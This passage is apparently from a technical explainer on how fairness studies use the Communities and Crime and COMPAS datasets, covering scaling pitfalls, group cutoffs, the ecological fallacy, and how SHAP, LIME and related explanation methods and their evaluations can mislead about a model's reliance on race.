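| Black share of 0.06 | 3% of residents |
| Black share of 0.50 | 26% of residents |
| Black share of 1.00 | 52% of residents or more |
| White share of 0.50 | 67% of residents |
| Asian share of 1.00 | 16% of residents or more |
| Violent crime rate of 0.70 | 1,700 per 100,000 residents |
| Population of 1.00 | 667,000 residents or more |

Clipping assigns a 1 to both a community that is 55 percent Black and one that is 95 percent Black, so no model trained on the scaled version can distinguish them by that column. It also gives the largest city, with 7.3 million residents, the same population value as a city of 700,000.

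Comparing scaled values across columns is also meaningless, because each column was scaled to its own range. If a community has a value of 0.30 for both white and Black income per person, the white figure is about $14,500 and the Black figure about $11,800. The UCI page warns against comparing these two columns.

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) appears to make this mistake anyway. The paper describes grouping communities by whether the percentage of Black residents was higher than that of white, Native American, Asian and Hispanic residents, but the columns it names, such as blackPerCap and whitePerCap, contain incomes. The mistake may be only in the description. If the code used those columns, though, the 227 communities in the paper's smaller group are places where Black residents' scaled income is high, and many of those communities may have few Black residents.

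The unnormalized version is better whenever the actual percentages matter, as they do for a cutoff such as "majority Black" or for any result meant for the public. It also lets researchers restore the Midwestern communities by predicting murder or robbery counts, since all 2,215 communities have a murder count and all but one have a robbery count. The scaled version is mainly useful for reproducing earlier papers.

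In the unnormalized version, a researcher who uses one crime column as the label has to remove the others from the inputs, because they leak information about the label. The assault rate alone has a correlation of 0.95 with the violent crime rate. Users of the SHAP package, which loads this version, should also check which label they have. One page of SHAP's documentation describes it as violent crimes per 100,000 people, while the page for another release describes it as non-violent crimes. Users can tell which it is from the average, which is about 589 for violent crimes and 4,908 for non-violent ones.

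### How studies choose groups and classes

Many fairness methods need two groups, so researchers often split communities at some percentage of Black residents. Le Quy and colleagues, following earlier papers, call a community "Black" if its scaled Black share is above 0.06, which is about 3 percent of residents. This gives 1,038 Black communities and 956 others. They then report that 94 percent of high-crime communities are "dominated" by Black residents, when the result shows only that 94 percent of those communities are more than about 3 percent Black, as are about half of all communities. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) also splits the data by Black share, into nearly equal groups of 1,032 and 962 communities.

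*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) sets the cutoff at more than 50 percent Black, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) sets it at 50 percent or more. Both use 1,994 communities, which suggests they used the scaled version of the data. If they applied the cutoff as 0.50 in the scaled column, their "majority Black" groups include places where only 26 percent of residents are Black.

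*Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) built a deliberately biased model that predicts high crime wherever the white share is below 0.5, then checked whether explanation methods identified that column. In the scaled version of the data, 0.5 means 67 percent white, so the model would predict high crime in many places with a white majority. This affects how one should describe the model's bias, but not the test itself, which only requires a model with a known rule.

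*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) treats race as a single attribute with four categories: 79 percent white, 11 percent Black, 6 percent Hispanic and 4 percent Asian. If these are percentages of communities, about 80 communities are classed as Asian. Asian residents are unlikely to be the largest group in that many places, since their average share is 2.7 percent. The paper may instead have classed each community by whichever race had the highest value in the scaled columns, where a community that is 16 percent Asian already gets the maximum value of 1.

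*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) avoids a cutoff and keeps the Black share as a continuous number, which loses less information. Others use several columns at once. The fairml copy follows an earlier paper and uses the Black share and the foreign-born share. Petrulionyte and colleagues use ten columns on race, age, immigration and language, and *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) uses 18, including the six columns for income by race. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) uses the poverty rate and no race column. A claim that a method reduced unfairness "on Communities and Crime" could therefore refer to any of these attributes.

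Papers also differ in how they turn the crime rate into two classes. Le Quy and colleagues label a community high-crime if its scaled rate is above 0.7, or about 1,700 violent crimes per 100,000 residents. Only 122 communities, or 6 percent, are above that cutoff. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) labels the 70 percent of communities with the most crime as high-crime, which puts the cutoff near 200. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* splits at the median, about 374. A community with a rate of 500 is therefore low-crime in the first study and high-crime in the other two.

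As with the COMPAS labels, the choice of rule affects how to read a model's accuracy. A model that always predicts the more common class is right 94 percent of the time under the first rule, 70 percent under the second and 50 percent with a split at the median. The choice may also change which columns matter, because the features that distinguish the most violent 6 percent of communities may not be the ones that distinguish the safest 30 percent.

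### A pattern across places may not hold for people

Communities with a larger share of Black residents tend to have more reported violent crime, but this pattern doesn't show whether Black residents commit more of it. Inferring the behaviour of individuals from averages for groups or places is called the *ecological fallacy*.

Suppose three towns each have 1,000 residents, and every resident belongs to either group A or group B. The table shows the number of offenders in each town and two ways they could be divided between the groups.

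| Town | Residents in group A | Offenders | Possibility 1: offending rates | Possibility 2: offending rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 19 | A 1%, B 2% | A 4%, B 1.7% |
| Centre | 300 | 34 | A 2%, B 4% | A 5%, B 2.7% |
| South | 500 | 45 | A 3%, B 6% | A 6%, B 3% |

Towns with more members of group A have more offenders. But under the first possibility, members of group A offend at half the rate of their neighbours in every town. Crime is higher in South for both groups, perhaps because there are fewer jobs, and more of group A lives there. Under the second possibility, they offend at about twice the rate of their neighbours, yet the town totals are the same as under the first.

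Communities and Crime contains only the equivalent of the first three columns, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. A model trained on it could give group A's share a large positive weight in either case, and a faithful explanation would report that weight. More rows or a better explanation method wouldn't help, because the data set doesn't record who committed the crimes.

The crime counts weaken the inference further. They cover all crimes reported in a place, whoever committed them, but the rate divides them by the number of residents. A town with many visitors will have a higher rate than a similar town with few, even if the residents of both behave the same way. Reporting and recording also vary, much as arrests do in the COMPAS data. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore say that their results on these data don't support causal claims or claims about fairness to individuals.

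## Computing how much a model relies on race

After training a model on the prepared data, a researcher can run an explanation method, usually SHAP or LIME, to estimate how much the model relies on race. Both methods change some of a person's details, run the model on the altered details and record how the prediction changes. The rule for choosing the replacement details can determine whether race gets a positive number, a negative one or zero, even when the model ignores the race column.

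### The Shapley formula and the steps of SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the columns, as in the earlier example of the loan applicant. One can picture revealing a defendant's columns one at a time and recording how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on what came before it, since a juvenile record may add little to a full count of prior offences. The Shapley value therefore averages each column's step over every possible order:

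φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of columns that leaves out column j

Here n is the number of columns, and v(S) is the expected prediction for a person when we know only their values in the columns in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when we also learn their value in column j. The fraction is the share of column orders in which exactly the columns in S come before j.

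The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide joint winnings among players. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists the properties that only this formula has. Among them, the values add up to the whole difference, two columns that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and a column that never changes v gets zero. But a column can change v, and so get a nonzero value, without appearing anywhere in the model.

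Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a way to apply the formula to any model. In its most common form it works like this:

1. Choose the background data, the rows that will supply values for unknown columns.
2. Choose a set of columns to treat as known. Keep the defendant's own values there, and copy the rest from a background row.
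3. Run the model on this mixed row, do the same with the other background rows, and average the outputs. The average is v(S).
4. Repeat for other sets of columns, covering all of them if there are few columns and a sample if there are many.
5. Combine the results with the formula.

Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, replaces the last step with a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients equal the Shapley values if it covers every set. The regression gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With seven columns, a set of one or six known columns gets ten times the weight of a set of three or four. Other versions use the structure of particular models. TreeSHAP works on models built from decision trees. For a linear model, the attribution is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), the column's coefficient in the model times the difference between this person's value and the average.

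The background data determine whom a person is compared with. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of explaining an older man's risk of death by comparing him only with other older men, which largely removes age and sex from the comparison. Similarly, a Black defendant can get different attributions from the same model depending on whether the background is white defendants or all defendants.

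Some users instead fill in unknown columns from a single baseline row, often all zeros. This is risky for a column like race, because the choice of which group to code as 0 is arbitrary and can change the attribution. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

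### One example in full

Suppose race R and prior record P are each 0 or 1. Half the people have R = 1. Of these, 60 percent have a prior record (P = 1), compared with 30 percent of people with R = 0, so 45 percent of everyone has one. The model is

prediction = 0.2 + 0.4P

The model has no race term. Its average prediction is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.38. For a person with R = 1 and P = 1, it predicts 0.60, so the difference to explain is 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22.

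There are two common ways to fill in the unknown columns. *Independent filling-in* draws them from the whole background, whatever the known columns are. *Conditional filling-in* draws them only from people who match on the known columns. (Papers also call these "marginal" or "interventional" and "observational".) They give these values of v:

| Known columns | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
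| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Race only | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Prior record only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the second row differs. If we know that R = 1 and fill in the prior record independently of R, 45 percent of the filled-in cases have a prior record and the average stays at 0.38. If we fill it in conditionally on R, 60 percent have one and the average is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.44.

Two columns can be added in only two orders. Under independent filling-in, race adds nothing in either order, so race gets 0 and the prior record gets 0.22. Under conditional filling-in, race adds 0.06 if it comes first (0.44 − 0.38) and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.03. The prior record adds 0.22 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, which averages to 0.19.

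So race gets either 0 or 0.03 for the same model, person and data. The conditional figure reflects a real difference in average predictions, which are higher for people with R = 1 because more of them have a record.

Conditional values can also change while the model stays fixed. If prior records were more common among people with R = 0 (60 percent versus 30 percent), the same person would get −0.03 for race from the same formula. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves in general that the sign can reverse in this way for a column the model never uses.

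A conditional value of zero also doesn't mean that a model ignores race. Suppose the model subtracts 0.072 from the prediction for everyone with R = 1, perhaps to discount arrests that reflect heavier policing. For our person, learning R first now raises the expected prediction by 0.024, and learning it second lowers it by 0.024. So race gets a value of zero under conditional filling-in, but −0.036 under independent filling-in.

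### The argument over filling in unknown columns

The disagreement goes back to the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined v conditionally, but approximated the conditional averages by treating the columns as independent, because the exact averages are hard to compute. Many papers still give the conditional definition, including the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But recent releases of TreeSHAP fill in missing values independently of the known ones by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). So a paper can give the conditional definition but report numbers that were computed independently.

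Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and that the definition should be changed to match it. A model's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, we should set it to a value and leave the others alone, as in any experiment. It doesn't matter that race and prior record are related in Broward County, because we can still change the race field on its own. They give the example of a model that outputs the first of two columns that are always equal. Conditional filling-in gives half the credit to the second column, which the model never uses.

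Critics object to the rows this experiment feeds the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises Aas and colleagues as arguing that filling in values independently tests a model on combinations that real data never contain, which can give highly correlated columns implausibly large attributions.

One argument for the conditional version is that it can show that predictions still follow race after someone deletes the race column but keeps its proxies. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with body mass index in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict deaths in a US health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, but conditional filling-in still gave it a sizeable attribution because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

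That advantage is modest. In the two-column example, the conditional attribution of 0.03 is half the difference between the average prediction for people with R = 1 (0.44) and the average for everyone (0.38). A researcher could compare those averages without Shapley values, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler correlation checks can also find proxies.

They conclude that the choice between independent and conditional filling-in depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a model of loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked columns to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when they used the ranking from independent filling-in. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent attribution is the effect of setting a column to its average. In the second, they took measurements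 of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional filling-in found more of the 40, because the model used some genes and left out others that were correlated with them.

Independent filling-in is better for finding out whether a model's formula uses the race column. Conditional filling-in helps show whether knowing someone's race would change our estimate of their prediction. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction between explaining a model and exploring relationships in the data.

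Neither version measures the real-world effects of race or any other factor. *FADO* (2026) tested three common SHAP variants on simulated data with known causes. The variants agreed closely, and among the decoy columns, all three gave the highest score to one that leaked the outcome, though its true effect was zero. In the COMPAS data, a column such as is_recid would cause the same problem. *cc-Shapley* (2026) proposes building causal knowledge into the calculation, but this requires a diagram of which columns cause which. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues point out that such a diagram is unavailable in most applications.

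Conditional filling-in is also harder to do well. The obvious method is to average over background rows that match the defendant, but few people in the COMPAS data share a defendant's exact age, number of prior offences and charge. Researchers therefore assume a convenient distribution, such as the normal, or train a second model to estimate the averages, and errors in that model affect the attribution. The software packages shapr and xplainfi compute conditional values, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that neither provides confidence intervals with established guarantees.

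### Altered rows that cannot exist

Suppose we want to explain the prediction for a community that is 90 percent Black. SHAP treats the Black share as known and takes the white share from a background community that is 90 percent white. The model then has to predict the crime rate of a place that is 90 percent Black and 90 percent white.

No such place can exist, so no training data could include it. A linear model extends its straight line to reach it, and a model built from decision trees returns whatever value its branches lead to. Two models that make the same predictions for every real community can therefore make very different predictions for this one, and their attributions for race can differ as a result.

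Race in the COMPAS data has a similar problem if a researcher splits it into one yes-or-no column per category, as many models require. For example, SHAP might compare a Black defendant with a background row for a white defendant. If SHAP keeps "Black: yes" and copies the other columns from the background row, the altered person is both Black and white. If it keeps "white: no" and copies "Black: no", the person has no race. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by running SHAP on the original race column and splitting it only inside the model.

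The racial shares in Communities and Crime, which are separate columns from the start, have no equally simple fix. Conditional filling-in would avoid most impossible rows if the estimates were good. Otherwise, a researcher can take all the shares from the same community as one block, though the block may still be inconsistent with the other columns. Impossible rows also make deception easier, as in the decoy experiments by Rawal and colleagues.

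### Credit spread over correlated columns

Near-copies of a column split credit much as the duplicate columns in the COMPAS data do. If twelve near-copies together add 0.12 to a prediction and split the credit evenly, each gets 0.01, and race, with 0.03, would rank above each of them.

This can happen in two ways. The model may give a little weight to each near-copy, and then either kind of filling-in will produce twelve small attributions. Or the model may use just one of them, and which one may depend on chance in training. Independent filling-in then gives that column the full 0.12 and the others nothing, while conditional filling-in still divides the credit among all twelve. The malware paper proves that if *m* columns carry the same information and the model uses only one, conditional filling-in cuts that column's attribution to 1/*m* of its former size.

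Splitting credit among correlated columns can lower or raise race's rank. In Communities and Crime, race might get little credit because dozens of columns correlated with the racial shares serve as proxies and receive part of it. Race might also rank high because other columns have split their credit with one another.

The usual remedy is to report attributions for groups of columns, most simply by adding up the individual values. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prefer to treat each group as a single player in the Shapley formula, so that SHAP reveals or hides all the group's columns together. They prove that the two methods agree if the model adds up a separate contribution from each group and the groups are statistically independent. In both data sets the groups are related, so the two methods can give different conditional results.

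Suppose we add a third column to the two-column example, an exact copy of the prior record that the model ignores, and use conditional filling-in. Race then comes first in only a third of the orders instead of half, so its attribution falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The two record columns get 0.10 each, for a total of 0.20. If we treat them as one group, we get the original attributions again, 0.19 for the record and 0.03 for race. With the group calculation, nobody can shrink the number for race by adding copies of another column.

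Grouping also makes the calculation much smaller, because seven groups have only as many subsets as seven columns. But someone has to choose the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping by meaning or by correlation and say there is no gold standard. A "race" group could contain only the racial shares or also the other columns that mention race, and that choice would change the model's measured reliance on race.

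### The steps of LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the standard software does with a table:

1. *Alter the case.* LIME divides each numeric column into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. It then makes thousands of altered copies of the person, picking a bin at random for each column and a value within it. Columns with categories, such as race, work in much the same way.
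2. *Query the model.* It records the model's prediction for every copy.
3. *Weight by closeness.* A copy that differs from the original in k columns gets the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is the *kernel width*. With a small width, only copies that closely resemble the person count.
4. *Fit a linear model.* LIME looks for the weights that best predict the model's output from which columns still match the original, and reports the largest of them.

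Formally, the last step picks the linear model g that minimises

Σ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model under study, xᵢ is an altered copy, zᵢ records which columns match, πᵢ is the closeness weight and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple.

For our person with R = P = 1 and the model 0.2 + 0.4P, LIME assigns 0 to race and about 0.40 to the prior record. SHAP with independent filling-in assigns 0.22 to the record. Both values for the record are correct, but LIME compares the person with someone who has no record, while SHAP compares the person with the average. The sizes of LIME and SHAP values therefore shouldn't be presented as if they were on the same scale.

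Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives a column the model never uses a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. SHAP with independent filling-in also gives such a column zero weight. But LIME draws every column separately, while SHAP copies all the unknown columns from one real row, so LIME makes even more impossible combinations. In Communities and Crime, about one in sixteen of LIME's altered copies would have both a Black share and a white share in the highest quarter, which few if any real communities have.

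The explanation also depends on the bins. Everyone in the same bins gets the same explanation, and a person who moves into a different bin, for example by turning a year older, can get a completely different one.

The kernel width is the most troublesome choice. Suppose a different model adds 0.1 to the prediction for R = 1 if a person has a prior record, as our person does, but subtracts 0.2 if they don't. If half the altered copies have a record, LIME gives race +0.06 with a width of 0.5 and −0.03 with a width of 1.5, because the wider setting gives more weight to copies without a record. With two columns, the software's default width is about 1.06, which gives −0.02.

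*Green LIME* (2025) notes that it is hard to choose a sensible width without knowing the shape of the model, which is what the user wanted LIME to reveal. A survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), includes one that sets the width automatically by balancing stability against accuracy. Users of this variant don't have to guess the width, but the results still depend on it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that results vary with how LIME draws the copies and how it measures closeness.

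Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, name the number of altered copies and the penalty as two more settings that affect how well LIME matches the model. Using more copies reduces random variation but takes longer, though Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds for 5,000 copies and a model with 1,000 trees. A stronger penalty pushes small weights towards zero, and *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) predicts that it will make vanishing weights more common. Users can also limit how many columns LIME reports, so race won't appear if it ranks sixth and the limit is five.

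Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested how much LIME varies from run to run on a research model that imitated COMPAS risk categories. They ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants and recorded the top five columns. Juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age kept appearing as the top five for both defendants. They took this as a sign that the explanation was trustworthy and that the COMPAS tool itself probably uses demographic information.

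The consistency suggests that random sampling was not a serious problem in those two cases. It is weaker evidence that the explanation was correct, because LIME can be consistently wrong. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues built artificial data in which different columns mattered for different groups of cases. At the default setting, LIME often chose the columns that separated the groups instead of those that mattered within a group. When they made the altered copies for one case ten times closer to the original, LIME found the right columns. Their conclusion about the COMPAS tool is weaker still, because they explained only an imitation of it.

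### How much SHAP changes from run to run

SHAP is also partly random. Users often draw about 100 background rows at random to save time, and when there are many columns, the software also samples which sets of columns to try. Hwang and colleagues tested how much the choice of background rows changes the results, using five types of model and four data sets on income, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk. They kept each model fixed, ran SHAP five times per person with different draws of 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

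The table gives their results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data that had the least stable top-three lists.

| Data set | People tested | Columns | Pairs of runs with a different top column | Pairs with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 9,192 | 8 | not given | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 49% |

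The attributions changed only slightly between runs. By the usual measure of distance between two sets of numbers, almost no pair of runs exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set using random attributions. But when several columns have similar attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them. One loan applicant had a clear prediction, a 94 percent chance of being a bad risk. Yet across five runs, the attribution for loan size ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank from first to sixth. A statement such as "race was the third most important feature" is therefore unreliable if it comes from one run and the next few columns have similar attributions.

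Runs agree more often when they use more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs of runs with a different top three fell from 49 percent with 100 rows to 19 percent with 1,600. Summarising the background with a clustering method called k-means made runs agree much more with each other, but not with a run that used every training row. On the same data set, 78 to 90 percent of the k-means results had a different top three from that full run. Conditional filling-in reduced the variation but didn't remove it. In a smaller test on the diabetes data, two runs had the same top three 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for independent filling-in.

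Hwang and colleagues did not test COMPAS or Communities and Crime, and the two data sets probably differ a lot. With seven COMPAS columns and all 6,172 filtered rows as background, an exact SHAP calculation takes about 790,000 model runs per defendant, which is feasible for a small model and involves no random sampling. Retraining the model could still change the result, and on their two smaller data sets, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually changed the results more than rerunning SHAP did.

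Communities and Crime is too large for an exact calculation with most models. The closest case in the study is a data set of heart records with 278 columns, for which SHAP evaluated 1,024 sets of columns per run. Two runs produced a different top column in 34 to 38 percent of comparisons and a different top three in 78 to 84 percent.

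## Testing an explanation method on these data

Neither data set includes correct explanations to compare against. A researcher can check a prediction of rearrest against ProPublica's record of what happened, but the files don't show how much a defendant's race contributed to a research model's output. Researchers therefore test for properties that a correct explanation should have. Any of these tests can score a wrong explanation well or a correct one badly.

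Knowledge about crime can't establish whether an explanation of a model is correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the columns responsible for the outcome from the columns that influence the model, and an explanation should name the columns that influence the model. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) show in *OpenXAI* how the two can differ. Suppose an outcome depends only on columns A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with them. A model can predict well from C and D alone. A faithful explanation of that model would name C and D, and anyone who graded it against the true causes of the outcome would mark it wrong.

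One way to avoid this problem is to use artificial data. Agarwal and colleagues generate rows in well-separated clusters with independent columns, and prove that any accurate model trained on those rows must rely on the intended columns. But the main difficulty of COMPAS and Communities and Crime is that race is correlated with many other columns, and data with independent columns don't have this difficulty. A method could pass on the artificial data and still divide credit badly between race and its proxies on the real data.

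### Recovering the weights of a simple model

Some models are simple enough that their weights can serve as an answer key. A logistic regression adds up weighted columns, as a linear model does, and converts the total into a probability. The test compares the top k columns in an explanation with the k columns that have the largest weights:

score = (number of columns in both lists) / k

Several of the methods in these studies use the model's *gradient*, the rate at which its output changes as one column changes slightly. The plain gradient method reports it directly. SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the person's row with random noise added, and gradient × input multiplies it by the person's value in each column. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline row to the person's row, and usually multiplies the average by the difference between the two rows.

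Agarwal and colleagues compared these methods with SHAP and LIME in OpenXAI, a benchmark with seven real data sets. One is COMPAS, with the 6,172 filtered rows and seven columns. The table gives their results for logistic regressions on two of the other data sets, home equity loans and the Adult census data. The table's last two columns are for the next test.

| Method | Match with weights, loans | Match with weights, Adult | Output change, loans | Output change, Adult |
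|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.126 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| Random lists | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.039 | 0.043 |

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients matched the weights perfectly or almost perfectly on every data set. The plain gradient was certain to match, because the gradient of a logistic regression is its list of weights multiplied by a single number, which doesn't change their ranking.

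SHAP did little better than random lists on the loan data, but it may still have described the model correctly. Suppose a linear model adds 0.10 to the predicted risk for each prior offence and 0.04 if R = 1. The average defendant has three prior offences, and half of all defendants have R = 1. For someone with three prior offences and R = 1, SHAP with independent filling-in gives 0.10 × (3 − 3) = 0 to prior offences and 0.04 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02 to race. Prior offences rank first by weight but race ranks first by SHAP, so SHAP scores zero with k = 1. Both rankings are correct, because a weight is the effect of raising a feature by one, while a SHAP value is how far the feature moves this person's prediction from the average.

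In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to using one answer key for every person, since an explanation of an individual prediction should depend on the individual. They also point out that the score ignores the size of the weights. The same explanation gets the same score whether a model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second column hardly matters in one case and matters almost as much as the first in the other. An explanation could therefore greatly overstate the contribution of race and still get a perfect score if it ranked race correctly.

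### Altering the top-ranked columns

Neural networks have no short list of weights to compare with, so researchers alter the columns that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output moves. If f is the model, x is a person and x′ is a copy of that person with random noise added to the top k columns, then

prediction gap = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over many noisy copies

A large gap counts in the explanation's favour. The reverse test adds noise to all the other columns, and there a small gap is better. Both tests keep the model fixed, unlike the deletion test by Liu and colleagues.

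LIME and the plain gradient score best in the table, but Rawal and colleagues argue that the design of the test favours them. LIME fits its weights to the model's outputs on altered copies of an input, and those weights are then tested on similar copies. As the noise gets smaller, the best possible explanation approaches the gradient. A high score may therefore show mainly that a method resembles LIME or the gradient.

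Choosing how much noise to add is also a problem. Suppose a model flags everyone for whom a column is above 0, and a person's value is 2. With a little noise, the value stays above 0, so the output never changes and the column looks useless, even though it is the only one the model uses. With a lot of noise, the output changes, but many of the noisy copies no longer resemble anyone in the data.

Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE that uses only real rows. It works like this:

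1. Take the top n columns in one person's explanation.
2. Find the people in the data who are most similar to that person on those columns alone.
3. Guess the model's output for the person from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for everyone, and report how often the guess is right.

They tried AXE on ten models of the decoy kind described earlier, which use a sensitive attribute to make predictions about real people but behave differently on artificial inputs. Four used COMPAS, four used Communities and Crime and two used German credit data. For each model they wrote some explanations that named the sensitive attribute and others that named a decoy, then checked which scored better. AXE gave the correct explanation the better score for all ten models. The prediction gap failed for three, and the reverse version failed for seven.

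The prediction gap did worse on COMPAS than that count suggests. For all four COMPAS models, explanations that named race scored 0.005 or 0.006, while those that named neither race nor a decoy scored between 0.009 and 0.075. Rawal and colleagues count two of these cases as successes because they compare race only with the decoys. On Communities and Crime, race had the highest score for all four models. The type of column may explain the difference. Race in COMPAS is usually a yes-or-no column, and modest noise may not push its value past a model's cutoff. A community's racial share can lie anywhere along a scale.

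AXE also has a weakness, because a column can help predict a model's output even if the model never uses it. An exact copy of the race column would produce the same neighbours as the original and so get the same score. In Communities and Crime, where dozens of columns carry information about race, AXE may be unable to distinguish a model that uses racial shares from one that uses family structure. The ten test models were easier cases because each used only one column for real rows.

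### Stability under small changes

Two defendants with nearly identical records should usually get similar explanations. To test this, researchers add a little noise to every column, explain the altered person, and add up the differences between the two sets of attributions:

instability = average of Σⱼ |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|

Agarwal and colleagues use a stricter version, which measures the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the inputs or in the model's output. They average the scores over all their data sets and report them on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients scored about 2 and the plain gradient about 3. LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad scored between roughly 10 and 15, the same range as randomly generated explanations. Some of that instability probably comes from random sampling inside the methods, since SHAP's explanation for the same person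 can change between runs.

A stable explanation can still be wrong. A program that printed "prior offences" for every defendant would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored them. Some faithful explanations have to be unstable. If a model flags everyone with three or more prior offences, the explanation should change sharply between a defendant with two and one with three. Stability is therefore most useful for comparing methods on a model whose output changes smoothly.

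### Agreement between methods

Another approach is to run two methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Suppose LIME and SHAP give these top-three lists for one defendant, with signs to show whether each column raised or lowered the predicted risk:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (+) | Days in jail (+) |
| 2 | Race (+) | Race (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Prior offences (+) |

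The lists share two of their three columns, so their *feature agreement* is 2/3. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared columns in the same position. Race is the only one, so the score is 1/3. *Sign agreement* counts the shared columns with the same sign. Prior offences is the only one, so the score is again 1/3. *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and sign, which no column has, so the score is 0. Reporting only the feature agreement would leave out that race raised the risk according to one method and lowered it according to the other.

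Two methods are also likely to agree by chance when there are few columns. If each picked three of the seven COMPAS columns at random, they would share at least two of them 37 percent of the time. With the 122 columns of Communities and Crime, this would happen about once in 800 tries. A feature agreement of 2/3 is therefore weak evidence on COMPAS that two methods have detected the same thing, and much stronger evidence on Communities and Crime.

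How closely the LIME and SHAP lists agree doesn't show whether either is correct. Both methods query the model on artificial rows, so a model that behaves oddly on such rows can distort both lists in the same way. Two correct lists can also differ, because the methods compare the person with different things.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna, Han and colleagues, introduced these four measures, along with two that compare the ranking of a chosen set of columns. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then trained four kinds of model to imitate the COMPAS tool's high and low ratings, and compared all 15 pairs of six explanation methods. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that columns near the top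 of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

Feature agreement was somewhat higher than the other scores, but the test almost guaranteed that. Krishna and colleagues compared the five columns each explanation ranked highest, out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three columns, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71.

Much of the disagreement was between two pairs of methods. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Only the second pair takes the person's own values into account, so the disagreement resembles the earlier difference between SHAP and the model's weights. In OpenXAI, however, Integrated Gradients matched the weights perfectly, probably because the benchmark's software leaves out the final multiplication by the person's values. If so, two papers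 can report results for "Integrated Gradients" that come from different calculations.

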